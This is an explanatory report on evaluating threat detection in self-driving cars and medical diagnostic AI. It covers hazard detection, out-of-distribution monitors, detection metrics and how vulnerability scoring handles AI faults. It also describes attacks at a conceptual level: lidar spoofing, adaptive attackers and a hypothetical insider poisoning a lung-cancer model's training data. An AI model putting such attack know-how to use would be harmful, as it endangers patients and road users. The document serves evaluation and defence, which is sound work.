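# Evaluating Threat Detection in Self-Driving Vehicles and Medical Diagnosis AI

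## What does threat detection mean in a vehicle or a diagnostic system?

A self-driving vehicle uses sensors and machine-learning software to steer, brake and accelerate without a person at the controls, at least on some roads. A diagnostic AI system reads a medical image or record and estimates whether the patient has a particular disease. Much of the work of both is detecting danger, such as a child stepping into traffic or an early tumour. Both can also fail because someone has tampered with their inputs or because they encounter a situation their developers didn't prepare them for. "Threat detection" can mean detecting the danger, the tampering or the unfamiliar situation. A system may detect one of these well and have no way to detect another, so a claim that it "detects threats" is hard to assess without knowing which kind of threat is meant.

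### Hazards, attacks and unfamiliar inputs

A hazard is a danger in the world that the system should notice, whether or not anyone intends harm. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A driverless Waymo taxi was travelling at 17 mph near a school when a nine-year-old crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. The car braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the software detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and that braking cut the car's speed to under 6 mph before contact.

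If Waymo's account is right, the car detected her about as soon as the line of sight allowed and still hit her. Whether it should have been going more slowly is a separate question. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into that question within days, noting that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby (NHTSA, 2026).

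In medicine the hazard is usually disease. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The system flagged 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures look low, presumably because of the long follow-up, since cancers that surfaced well after a mammogram was read as clear still counted as misses.

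An attack is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail. Many vehicles carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. In *SoK*, a review of 48 studies, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) describe how forged signals can make lidar register a "phantom" obstacle. Feeding a sensor false signals so that it reports something that is not there, or misses something that is, is called spoofing. A hazard detector that calls for braking at the phantom is responding correctly to the data it receives, so an attack detector has to establish that the data are false. In medicine, an intruder on a hospital network could alter a scan to remove a tumour. Even an accurate cancer detector would then find nothing, because the tumour is no longer in the image. The hardest attacks to detect come from an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs attacks to get past it, so a detector that catches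 every attack in a fixed collection may catch few of an adaptive attacker's.

An unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution", input is one unlike the data on which developers trained the model. It need not be hazardous or come from an attacker. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) give the example of a traffic-sign reader built for the European market. A Chinese sign is unfamiliar to this reader because it lies outside the system's operating conditions, which are the roads, weather, patients, scanners and uses for which engineers designed a system (for vehicles, the "operational design domain"). But a rare European sign within those conditions can also be unfamiliar if it appeared in only a few training images. A car may therefore encounter unfamiliar inputs even on its approved roads.

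In medicine, for example, some software identifies tumours by chemical marks on their DNA. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* reports that a tumour of a type missing from the training data may, in rare instances, still get a high-confidence prediction. The model's confidence then gives no warning, which is one reason researchers have developed separate scores for how unfamiliar an input is. Even obvious mismatches can be hard to detect. *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* tested two simple image-processing checks for telling side-on chest X-rays from frontal ones, and both did badly.

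### From sensor to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual sequence of steps in a self-driving vehicle. Cameras, radar, lidar and positioning equipment collect raw data. Detection software finds objects and labels them. Tracking links detections from one moment to the next, so that a cyclist in twenty successive images counts as one cyclist with a speed and a direction. Prediction forecasts where each road user will go over the next several seconds. Planning then chooses a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking commands.

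Hazard detection is spread over several of these steps. A pedestrian standing on the pavement is not much of a hazard until the system predicts that she will move into the road. In a July letter to Tesla, the regulator NHTSA (2026) similarly defines "object and event detection and response" broadly, to include recognising objects, preparing to respond, and responding.

An error early in the chain can affect how the vehicle drives, but it does not always do so. Khan and colleagues stress that each module relies on the output of the one before, so a mistake in perception (the detection and tracking steps) can lead to a bad forecast and then to sudden braking or a collision. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, an earlier review with the same short title, point out that a missed object may be too far away to affect emergency braking, or that tracking may tolerate a gap in detection. They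 ran attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that results for the detector alone often contradicted results for the whole driving system. Replaying recorded footage to a detector would not have shown this, because it requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it encounters next, as they do in driving.

Attack detection belongs mostly at the sensors and at the point where software combines their data. If the camera shows empty road where the lidar registers a solid object, the mismatch may indicate an attack. Researchers have also concentrated their attacks on this stage. More than 86% of the work Shen and colleagues collected targeted perception, and none studied prediction or planning.

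Systems usually recognise unfamiliar inputs with a monitor, a detector that checks another AI component while it runs and raises an alert when that component's output is unreliable. Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which are monitors inside the model, from wrappers, which are monitors around it. A filter is efficient because only one algorithm has to run, but its performance depends on that of the model it checks. A wrapper checks the model independently but requires a second algorithm.

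An alarm is useful only if it leads to a fallback, such as stopping the car or handing the case to a person. Fallbacks can run out of capacity. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes requested a confirmation check first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to congestion on streets that were already jammed. The cars had correctly detected an unusual situation, but there wasn't enough capacity to answer their requests promptly.

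Some vehicles combine these steps. In an "end-to-end" design, one trained system turns raw sensor data into a plan or even control commands. *To New Beginnings* (2025) surveys intermediate designs that merge detection, tracking and prediction in various combinations. However, *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes current systems as mostly modular. The choice affects testing because a merged system may have fewer intermediate outputs for a monitor or an outside evaluator to check.

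### From scan to treatment

The diagnostic chain involves more people. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* describes one such chain in a working hospital. The image goes from the scanner into the patient's electronic record, and as soon as the scan is complete, a server sends the image and clinical data to the model. Within seconds, a draft report appears in the software the radiologist uses to view the image and write the final version. Other clinicians then use that final report to decide on treatment.

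Elsewhere the model's output is an alert or a place in a queue. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes software that reorders radiologists' worklists so that urgent scans come up sooner. The prostate-cancer tool in *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* takes images from the hospital's archive and sorts cases by risk. One senior radiologist reads a low-risk case, while a high-risk case gets two readings with the model's support. If the model misses a tumour and rates the case low-risk, the tumour goes unflagged and the case gets one reading instead of two.

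In diagnostic imaging, hazard detection happens first in the model and again when the radiologist reads the image. Attack detection has to cover the whole path from scanner to model, including the archive, to establish whether the model receives the same image the scanner produced. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs runs just before the model or alongside it. When it flags a case, the natural fallback is for a radiologist to read it without the model's help, as in ordinary practice.

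*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* tested several such monitors on a deployed model that outlines the liver, using clinical data from 73 sites in eight countries. It argues that clinics need to know when the model has actually failed, whereas earlier work mostly looked for preset kinds of anomaly, such as a particular disease or a change of hospital. In one of its examples, the model failed on a seriously ill patient because the liver was full of metastases, which made the scan hard to process.

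The data from a whole site can also be unfamiliar, even if no single mammogram looks odd. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that when the Google mammography system ran live on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, without influencing care, the data had shifted enough to require a new alarm threshold.

### Counting misses and false alarms

A detector can be wrong in two ways. A miss is a threat that was present and that the detector did not report; a false alarm is a report of a threat that was not there. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* gives real counts for software that looks for bleeding inside the skull in emergency patients. These are the results for the best of the three products, "AI C", on 3,902 cases:

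| | Bleed present | No bleed |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 159 correct alarms | 39 false alarms |
| **No alarm** | 17 misses | 3,687 correct silences |
| **Total** | 176 | 3,726 |

Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the detector reports. AI C reported 159 of 176 bleeds (left column), or 90.3%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases in which the detector raises no alarm, which for AI C was 3,687 of 3,726 (right column), or 99.0%. The weakest product missed 68 of the same 176 bleeds, for a sensitivity of 61.4%, though its specificity was still 97.2%. Two human readers missed 24 and 8. Even with a specificity of 99.0%, about one in five of AI C's alarms was false, because bleeds were rare among these patients.

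The same table works for an attack detector or a monitor if "bleed present" is replaced with "attack present" or "model failing". The table is harder to fill in for a moving car because a drive is continuous and has no unit as obvious to count as a scan. The number of times the system correctly raises no alarm depends on whether a "case" is a camera image, a pedestrian or a mile.

### Safety and security

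Safety engineering deals with harm that can occur without an attacker, while security engineering deals with harm that an attacker causes. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on how Chinese technical writing translates "safety" and "security", lists the typical sources of safety risk as failures, functional shortcomings, operating errors, foreseeable misuse and complex interactions. It cites ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm.

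The car industry has written the division into separate standards. According to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), ISO 26262 covers hardware faults and software failures, ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. Hazard detection and unfamiliar inputs fall mainly under ISO 21448, and attacks under ISO/SAE 21434, but the categories don't match the standards exactly. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) calls security a prerequisite for safety and reports the criticism that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 deals adequately with AI.

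When a camera is blinded, the failure can lie in detecting hazards or in detecting that the camera cannot see. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns nine incidents involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that senses only with cameras and relies on the driver as its fallback. Tesla had installed a monitor to detect when the cameras could not see properly. In the crashes the agency reviewed, which involved conditions such as glare and airborne dust, the monitor missed the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In some of them the software had also lost track of the vehicle ahead, or had never detected it, so hazard detection and the monitor both failed.

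These are safety failures because low sun is not an attack. If a person had pointed a bright light at the same camera, the image might have looked much the same, but it would have been a security failure. The definition of reduced visibility in NHTSA's July letter covers "light sources" that keep the system from classifying objects properly, with no mention of who or what causes them. That seems right for the driver, who needs a warning either way. A tester has to separate the two cases, because weather records and road maps give some idea of how often a car will drive into low sun, but a person with a lamp can choose the bend, the time and the car.

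## How do these failures differ from ordinary software security failures?

An ordinary security flaw is a mistake in a program or its settings that lets someone do what the owner meant to forbid. Usually, someone reports the flaw, it gets a number in a public database, the software maker releases a corrected version, and customers install it. Whether this routine would work for a detector that misses hazards depends on how similar the two kinds of failure are. Two cases from medical imaging, one real and one hypothetical, give some idea.

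### An archive flaw and a missed cancer

The real case concerns IntelePACS, an image archive made by Intelerad Medical Systems. An image archive, or PACS, stores a hospital's scans and sends them to the people and programs that read them. According to Yesil (2026), in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a recall over a flaw that let attackers take over an administrator's session, then alter or delete study data and lock staff out. The software remained in use during the recall, and Intelerad told hospitals to restrict access while it developed patches.

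*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a model that reads scans across a hospital network begins to miss early lung cancers, mostly in certain demographic groups. An insider has slipped about 250 altered images into its training set of a million. Training data with too few patients from those groups could cause much the same misses without an insider, and most of the comparison with ordinary software security failures applies either way.

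People can find a security flaw before it hurts anyone. Yesil doesn't name the finder of the IntelePACS flaw, but two similar cases are better documented. CISA's *INFINITT Healthcare INFINITT PACS*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, credits Piotr Kijewski of the Shadowserver Foundation with reporting three flaws in another archive. The HIPAA Journal reports that GE HealthCare found a flaw in one of its image viewers during routine testing and knew of no misuse. People would find the lung model's fault that early only if they tested the model on enough early cancers from the affected groups. Otherwise, somebody has to notice what the patients who return with advanced disease have in common. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that it would take six to twelve months to discover a poisoned radiology model, and in their opening scenario it takes years. These figures come from threat modelling,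 so they are educated guesses about incidents that nobody has recorded.

An engineer can reproduce the archive flaw by installing an affected version and repeating the steps. A single miss by the model is about as easy to reproduce, since the same scan normally gets the same answer, but every detector misses something, so one miss is little evidence of a fault. The fault is a sensitivity that is too low in one group, and demonstrating it requires many confirmed cancers from that group. With only ten, a model with a true sensitivity of 80% will catch six or fewer about one time in eight by chance.

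Severity ratings for security flaws usually come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attack needs an account or a mistake by a user, and how badly it would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. None of these criteria measures harm to patients. One INFINITT flaw let unauthorised users access system resources over the network with no account and little effort. CISA rated the damage to confidentiality high and the damage to integrity and availability nil, for a score of 8.7. The other two flaws allowed an attacker with an account to upload files that could compromise the system, and each scored 5.3.

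The FDA classifies recalls by the likelihood and severity of harm to patients. The IntelePACS recall is Class 2, the middle class, for products that may cause temporary or reversible harm or that have only a remote chance of causing serious harm. To rate the lung model, an assessor would have to estimate how many patients belong to the affected groups, how many extra cancers the model misses, how many of those a radiologist would catch anyway and how much a delay worsens the outcome. The FDA can use such estimates to assign a recall class, but the CVSS questions don't cover them.

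An engineer can repair the archive by changing the faulty code, then verify the repair by trying the attack again. INFINITT corrected its flaws in version 3.0.11.5 BN10, so a hospital can check for the fix by reading the version number. The lung model has no faulty line of code to change. Its developer could lower the alarm threshold, which would catch more cancers but raise more false alarms. The developer could also collect more scans from the affected groups and retrain the model, but this may change its answers on scans it used to read correctly. To verify that repair, the developer would have to repeat the clinical test on every group, including those that had no problem.

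Ordinary repairs don't always go smoothly either. The HIPAA Journal describes flaws in a toolkit for DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The toolkit's maintainer had corrected the source code but hadn't published a release that users could install. In November 2026, JVN (2026), Japan's public database of software flaws, relayed a new advisory about code-execution flaws in the same INFINITT component. A successful retest shows that one method of attack is blocked, but others may still work.

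### Which differences hold up?

Both detection systems and ordinary software can fail without an attacker. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall IntelePACS Image fusion module* (2025) concerns an earlier fault in the same archive. The software miscalculated the standard uptake value, a measure of how much radioactive tracer a tissue has absorbed, for scans taken on days when clocks change. The calculation corrects for the tracer's decay since the injection, so it depends on the elapsed time. The most common tracer loses half its radioactivity in about 110 minutes, so a one-hour error would change the result by a factor of 2^(60/110), or about 1.46. Doctors use this value to judge whether a growth is likely to be cancer, and the notice warns of incorrect diagnoses.

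Other imaging recalls are similar. Health Canada's *IntelePACS®* describes a bug that could permanently erase clinical information when staff edited a study. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Merge PACS* (2026) says that thumbnails from one patient's study might appear while another patient's was open. Iversen's *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall* (2026) describes a flaw that exposes login credentials. This flaw does involve an attacker, but the attacker must be physically at the workstation.

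| Product | Fault | Attacker needed? | Instructions to users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelePACS | Attackers can hijack administrator sessions | Yes | Restrict access | Yesil |
| Centricity Universal Viewer | Workstation exposes login credentials | Yes, on site | Follow the manual's security controls | The HIPAA Journal |
| IntelePACS image fusion | Wrong uptake values on clock-change days | No | Correct the times and recalculate | FDA |
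| IntelePACS case editor | Clinical information disappears | No | Contact the maker for more information | Health Canada |
| Merge PACS | Another patient's thumbnails appear | No | Turn off automatic refresh | FDA |

Regulators put all five in the middle severity class (Health Canada calls its version Type II). That suggests the classes are coarse and that regulators rate the danger to patients without much regard to whether anyone intends it. Security differs from safety in that it involves an attacker, but this is true for both AI and other software.

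The distinction between identifiable code and learned behaviour is sounder. Once Intelerad understood the clock bug, it could tell hospitals to check only the scans taken on clock-change days since 2022. Nobody can narrow down the lung model's misses in this way by inspecting the model, because the fault is spread over a very large number of learned values. A hospital would have to re-read every scan the model had cleared in the affected groups, and it might have the groups slightly wrong. Some failures of AI products are in ordinary code, such as the code that resizes an image before the model receives it, and an engineer can fix those like any other bug.

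The time available to respond differs more between driving and medicine than between AI and other software. A car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres every second, so a warning that arrives three seconds late may be useless. An analyst with an intrusion alert usually has minutes or hours to respond, and a radiologist with a doubtful result can often take as long. A vehicle's fallback therefore has to work without waiting for anyone to investigate.

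The lung model is easier to switch off than the archive. Radiologists can read scans without the model, as long as the hospital still employs enough of them. Shutting down the archive would stop them from retrieving the scans, which is presumably why Intelerad asked for tighter access instead. A moving car is the hardest of the three to switch off because it must keep detecting hazards while it finds a place to stop, possibly with the same sensors that prompted the alarm.

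Whether anyone can undo the harm depends mostly on what happened before the failure was discovered. A hospital can recalculate an uptake value or restore a deleted scan if it has a backup, but it can't recover the months in which an undetected tumour grew, whether the cause was a learned fault, a wrong clock or an intruder. It can't undo the theft of records either. But a serious missed detection in a car or a clinic normally causes physical harm, while many security breaches end in lost data or money.

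It can also be hard to tell an attack from an accident. Abtahi and colleagues point out that misses concentrated in certain groups would resemble known disparities in health care, so people might not suspect tampering. An archive is in principle easier to investigate, because its logs may show who changed a study and when. But an intruder who has taken over an administrator's session can make changes under the administrator's name, and investigators then have to work out who really made them. With a retrained model, investigators may have no record to start from, because the model doesn't contain a list of which images caused which errors.

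### Why no one can prove that a car notices every pedestrian

The two kinds of failure differ most in what counts as a correct answer. Formal verification proves that a program has a stated property on every possible input, with a computer checking each step of the proof. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. This work used to be very slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

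One of the new results covers single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips. It shows that they can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Roughly, the property is:

*For every input x of size at most N, each time program P reads or writes memory while processing x, the address lies within memory that P may use.*

Every term here has an exact meaning. An address is a number, and "within" compares it with other numbers. The proof covers every input up to the limit, whereas ordinary testing would cover only the inputs someone thought to try.

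A similar statement about a car might be:

*For every sensor reading x, if x shows a pedestrian, then detector D reports one.*

D is completely defined, because a trained network is just a long calculation. The difficulty is defining "x shows a pedestrian". Pedestrians push prams, use wheelchairs, wear costumes and stand half hidden behind van doors, and nobody has a formula that picks out all the patterns of pixels and laser returns they produce. Such a formula would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and if it ran fast enough, engineers could install it in place of D.

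Even with a perfect formula, the sensor reading isn't always enough to establish what is there. A life-size photograph on the side of a bus can produce nearly the same camera image as a person standing in front of the bus, and a child behind an SUV isn't in the image at all. Diagnosis has the same difficulty. The correct answer for a scan may come from a biopsy or years of follow-up, and even then experts can disagree about borderline cases.

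Researchers can prove narrower properties of neural networks, and a common one is local robustness. For example, a proof might start with an image x₀ that a person has labelled "pedestrian" and show that the network gives the same label to every image x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than a small amount ε (‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε). This rules out one form of tampering with that picture, but it gives no guarantee about the next pedestrian, whose image will differ from x₀ in almost every pixel.

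Some networks allow stronger proofs. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) examined a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The system's inputs are quantities such as distance, direction and speed, so a useful rule can be stated exactly. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that over a stated range of inputs the networks never report that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Learned behaviour can therefore sometimes be proved to follow a rule, but a camera system lacks a definition of the thing it should find. Engineers can also write exact rules for a car's planning software, such as a minimum following distance that depends on speed and braking, but a proof that the planner obeys them doesn't guarantee safety if the detections it receives are wrong.

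Specifications for ordinary software can also be incomplete. A proof of memory safety would not have caught the clock bug, because the bug may not have involved any incorrect memory access. Catching it would have required specifying how the calculation should behave on a day with 23 or 25 hours, and a programmer who remembered to do that would probably have avoided the bug. But once someone thinks of the clock change, they can calculate the correct result, whereas listing more kinds of pedestrians never produces a definition of a pedestrian.

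### Where ordinary security has the same problems

Much security work also depends on detectors that make errors. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why few organisations used machine learning to detect intrusions from unusual network traffic, although researchers had studied the idea extensively. They argued that a false alarm uses up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Good training data is also scarce, and normal traffic varies enormously. They also described a "semantic gap": the software flags unusual activity, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack.

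All of that would apply to a monitor that flags unfamiliar scans. Intrusion and malware detectors face adaptive attackers too. So a hospital should judge its intrusion detector much as it judges its cancer model, by sensitivity and specificity on realistic cases. It is more useful to separate faults that break a stated rule from detectors that are wrong some of the time than to separate security from AI, because both fields have plenty of each.

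Ordinary software security failures can also cause bodily harm. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) describes radiology departments as particularly vulnerable to cyberattacks. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, can delay care across a city. In June 2024 it hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a blood result had contributed to a patient's death. A researcher credited with reporting a flaw in Orthanc, another medical image server, told SecurityWeek that an attacker could use the flaw to delete critical X-rays. He also said he had seen 615 Orthanc servers exposed to the internet.

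Attackers can also get into AI systems through ordinary software flaws. MONAI Label is a server on which radiologists and researchers use AI models to outline organs and tumours in scans. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) describes a flaw that, under the default settings, let anyone who could reach the server write files outside the upload folder without logging in. An intruder could replace parts of the program itself, and so would not need to fool the model with an altered scan. People also train new models on images labelled with such tools, so a break-in could lead to poisoning, the corruption of training data.

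That case shows how the routine for ordinary flaws works when a flaw is urgent. Programmers added the fix to the project's code on 19 October 2026, but the first release containing it came out on 22 November. The next day CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws and gave federal agencies three days to act. On 25 November another release fixed two more critical flaws. As Suriq stresses, a hospital can't learn whether someone had already got in just by installing an update.

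Three days would be too short a deadline for repairing the lung model, because collecting the scans, retraining and retesting would take longer. But a hospital could stop using the model the same afternoon. Vehicle regulators already apply recalls to driving behaviour. Waymo, for example, recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had passed stopped school buses.

### How identifiers and severity scores handle AI faults

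The number in the MONAI Label case, CVE-2026-133968, comes from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main international list of security flaws. An entry lets a hospital, a software maker and a government agency refer to the same flaw in the same versions of a product. CVE's rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. A flaw in the server around a model easily meets that definition, but the lung model with skewed training data doesn't, because there is nothing to exploit.

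Attacks on learned behaviour fall in between. CVE-2019-20634 concerns an email filter from the security company Proofpoint. The filter included its scores in message headers, and outsiders could use them to build a copy of the model and study what it let through. The entry describes the leaked scores, which an ordinary code change could remove. It does not assign separate identifiers to the kinds of unwanted message that the filter tends to pass. In 2020 the CERT Coordination Center, which helps makers and researchers handle reported flaws, published a note warning that attackers can make a broad family of machine-learning classifiers give wrong answers. The warning is accurate and useful, but it covers a technique used in many products, and there is no version number at which the problem is fixed.

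CVSS does not fit such attacks well, because its questions work best when an attack either succeeds or fails under known conditions. An attack on a car's camera might succeed on a third of attempts, from some angles and in some light, and the resulting miss might or might not affect the driving. Version 4, published in 2023, lets an assessor record that an attack could injure someone, but the base scores that advisories usually print leave this out. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme, has written a guide to applying the scores to medical devices, which adds questions about clinical use. The guide helps with an archive or an infusion pump, but it still starts from a vulnerability, so it is little help with a model that is simply bad at finding a certain tumour.

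The US standards agency NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* in 2025 to establish common names for attacks on AI. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. For models that classify or predict, including the detectors in cars and clinics, the main categories are evasion (altering an input so that the finished model gets it wrong), poisoning and attacks on privacy. Testers can use these categories to say which attacks they covered. The categories don't provide a severity score or an ID number for a particular fault, and they cover only deliberate attacks.

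If an insider planted the 250 images in the lung model's training set, the missed cancers result from an attack covered by NIST's taxonomy, and a security team would have reason to investigate. If the training set merely contained too few patients from the affected groups, the same missed cancers are a matter for the manufacturer's quality department and the medical regulator. The hospital won't know the cause when the first late diagnoses come in, so it needs a way to report missed cancers without first establishing why they were missed.

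## Which measurements show that a detector is good enough?

To judge how far to trust an alarm, a doctor needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct. Sensitivity and specificity alone don't determine this value, because it also depends on the base rate, or how often the threat occurs among the cases the detector sees. Among emergency patients, 4.5% of whom had a bleed, about 80% of AI C's alarms were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 30% of its alarms would be correct in a group where only 0.5% had a bleed.

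### Predictive value and the base rate

The formula comes from counting. Suppose a detector sees N cases and a share b of them contain a threat. With sensitivity s, it raises s × b × N correct alarms. The other (1 − b) × N cases are harmless, and with specificity c it raises (1 − c) × (1 − b) × N false alarms. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms removes N:

*Positive predictive value = s·b / (s·b + (1 − c)·(1 − b))*

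If 0.5% of people have a disease, then 500 people in a population of 100,000 have it. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 450 of them, along with 9,950 of the 99,500 healthy people. Of these 10,400 alarms, 450, or 4.3%, are correct.

The reason is easier to see using odds. This test flags 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones, so an alarm multiplies the odds of disease by nine. The odds start at 1 to 199, so one alarm raises them only to 9 to 199. An alarm from a second test with the same error rates would raise them to 81 to 199, a probability of about 29%, if the two tests' errors were independent.

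Whether 4.3% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a radiologist takes a second look, the test is useful, because it has narrowed the search to about a tenth of the original group, which includes 450 of the 500 sick people. If an alarm leads straight to surgery, the test is terrible. Developers can also inflate the figure by testing on a collection in which half the cases are diseased, where the same test would have a predictive value of 90%, so a hospital should recalculate it with its own base rate.

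Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. He imagined a small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so only 20 of the million records are signs of an intrusion. Even if a detector flagged all 20, its false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be correct. Sensitivity matters much less here. If the detector caught only 70% of the intrusive records, the share of correct alarms would fall from two-thirds to 58%. Axelsson guessed at the number of intrusions, but the conclusion holds for any rare threat. He also expected that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all.

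### Detectors that decide many times a second

A car's detectors make far more decisions than a hospital's. Suppose an attack detector checks the sensor data 10 times a second and has a false alarm rate of 0.1% (a specificity of 99.9%, which is higher than AI C's). If each check counts as a separate decision, the detector makes 36,000 decisions an hour and raises 36 false alarms, too many for passengers to tolerate if the car brakes for each one.

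An obvious remedy is to require several alarms in a row. The table shows the benefits and drawbacks this would have if errors in different frames were independent, for a detector that recognises an attack in 90% of frames and for one that recognises it in 50%.

| Alarms required in a row | False alarms | Average time to alarm (90% of frames) | Average time to alarm (50% of frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
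| 1 | 36 an hour | 0.11 s | 0.2 s |
| 2 | 1 every 28 hours | 0.23 s | 0.6 s |
| 3 | 1 every 28,000 hours | 0.37 s | 1.4 s |

The three-alarm rule greatly reduces false alarms, and its drawback looks small, at least for the better detector. But the rule would never detect an attack that lasted only two frames, and the false alarm figures are much too low because errors in neighbouring frames are not independent. A wet road or a reflective lorry that confuses the detector in one frame is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If each false alarm has an even chance of being followed by another in the next frame, the 36 false alarms an hour come in about 18 runs, and a quarter of those runs last three frames or more. The three-alarm rule would then produce 4.5 false alarms an hour instead of one every three years.

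Misses persist for the same reason. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a car that a lidar detector had followed for some time, lost for three frames and then found again. The car was far away and black, and black surfaces absorb laser light. If tracking software assumed that each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, those three frames would lower its estimated probability that the car exists from 99.9% to 11%. If it allowed for persistent misses, the estimate would fall only to 87.5%.

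Safety arguments can go wrong in the same way. *The missing link* (2021), a guide to building safety cases for perception, points out that the danger usually lies in a sequence of errors, while engineers measure the detector one frame at a time. If the surface of an oncoming car causes the errors, they will continue in every frame. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which tracking software forgets a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed the car in 10% of frames independently, the chance of missing it in 14 given frames in a row would be 1 in 100 trillion. If it still missed 10% of frames, but nine out of ten misses were followed by another miss, the chance would be about 1 in 40.

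Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) argue in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that the usual accuracy scores hide how long each gap in detection lasts, and that one long gap may matter more than the average. For their simulations, they replaced a car's perception software with a model that made objects vanish at random. This let them set the share of time an object was missing separately from the length of each gap. A detector that loses a pedestrian for one frame in every ten is probably tolerable, but one that loses her for a full second in every ten seconds is much more dangerous, even though the average is the same.

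Looking at several frames together can still help. *TRIM* (2026) tested a monitor that checks a lidar detector's internal activity for signs that the detector is about to miss an object. The version that tracked this activity over several frames recognised failures better than an otherwise matched single-frame version, presumably because many failures build up gradually, for example as one vehicle slides behind another. Some attack detectors add up evidence of an attack over time and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold, so one normal-looking frame does not erase the earlier evidence. However, *OT-DETECT* (2026) proves for one such detector that a higher threshold gives better control of false alarms but weaker guarantees on misses and delay.

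### Comparing detectors across thresholds

Most detectors give each case a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold, so their sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold chosen. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. Developers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen threat gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. The area is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

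Two detectors can have the same area under the ROC curve and behave very differently. In a simplified example, each detector's curve consists of two straight lines. Detector A's curve rises from the origin to 81% sensitivity at a 1% false alarm rate, then runs straight to the top right corner. It detects most threats with few false alarms but can barely tell the rest from harmless cases. Detector B's curve bends at 99% sensitivity and a 19% false alarm rate. It can dismiss most harmless cases while missing few threats, but it can't separate the remaining harmless cases from real threats.

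| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sensitivity at a 1% false alarm rate | 81% | 5% |
| False alarm rate at 95% sensitivity | 74% | 18% |

Detector B is useless if an alarm makes a car brake hard, because false alarms then have to be rare, but it may be the better choice if an alarm sends a scan to a second reader. The area under the ROC curve can't show this difference because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. The area can also fall when a detector is used on new patients, as it did for a sepsis-warning model from the hospital software company Epic.

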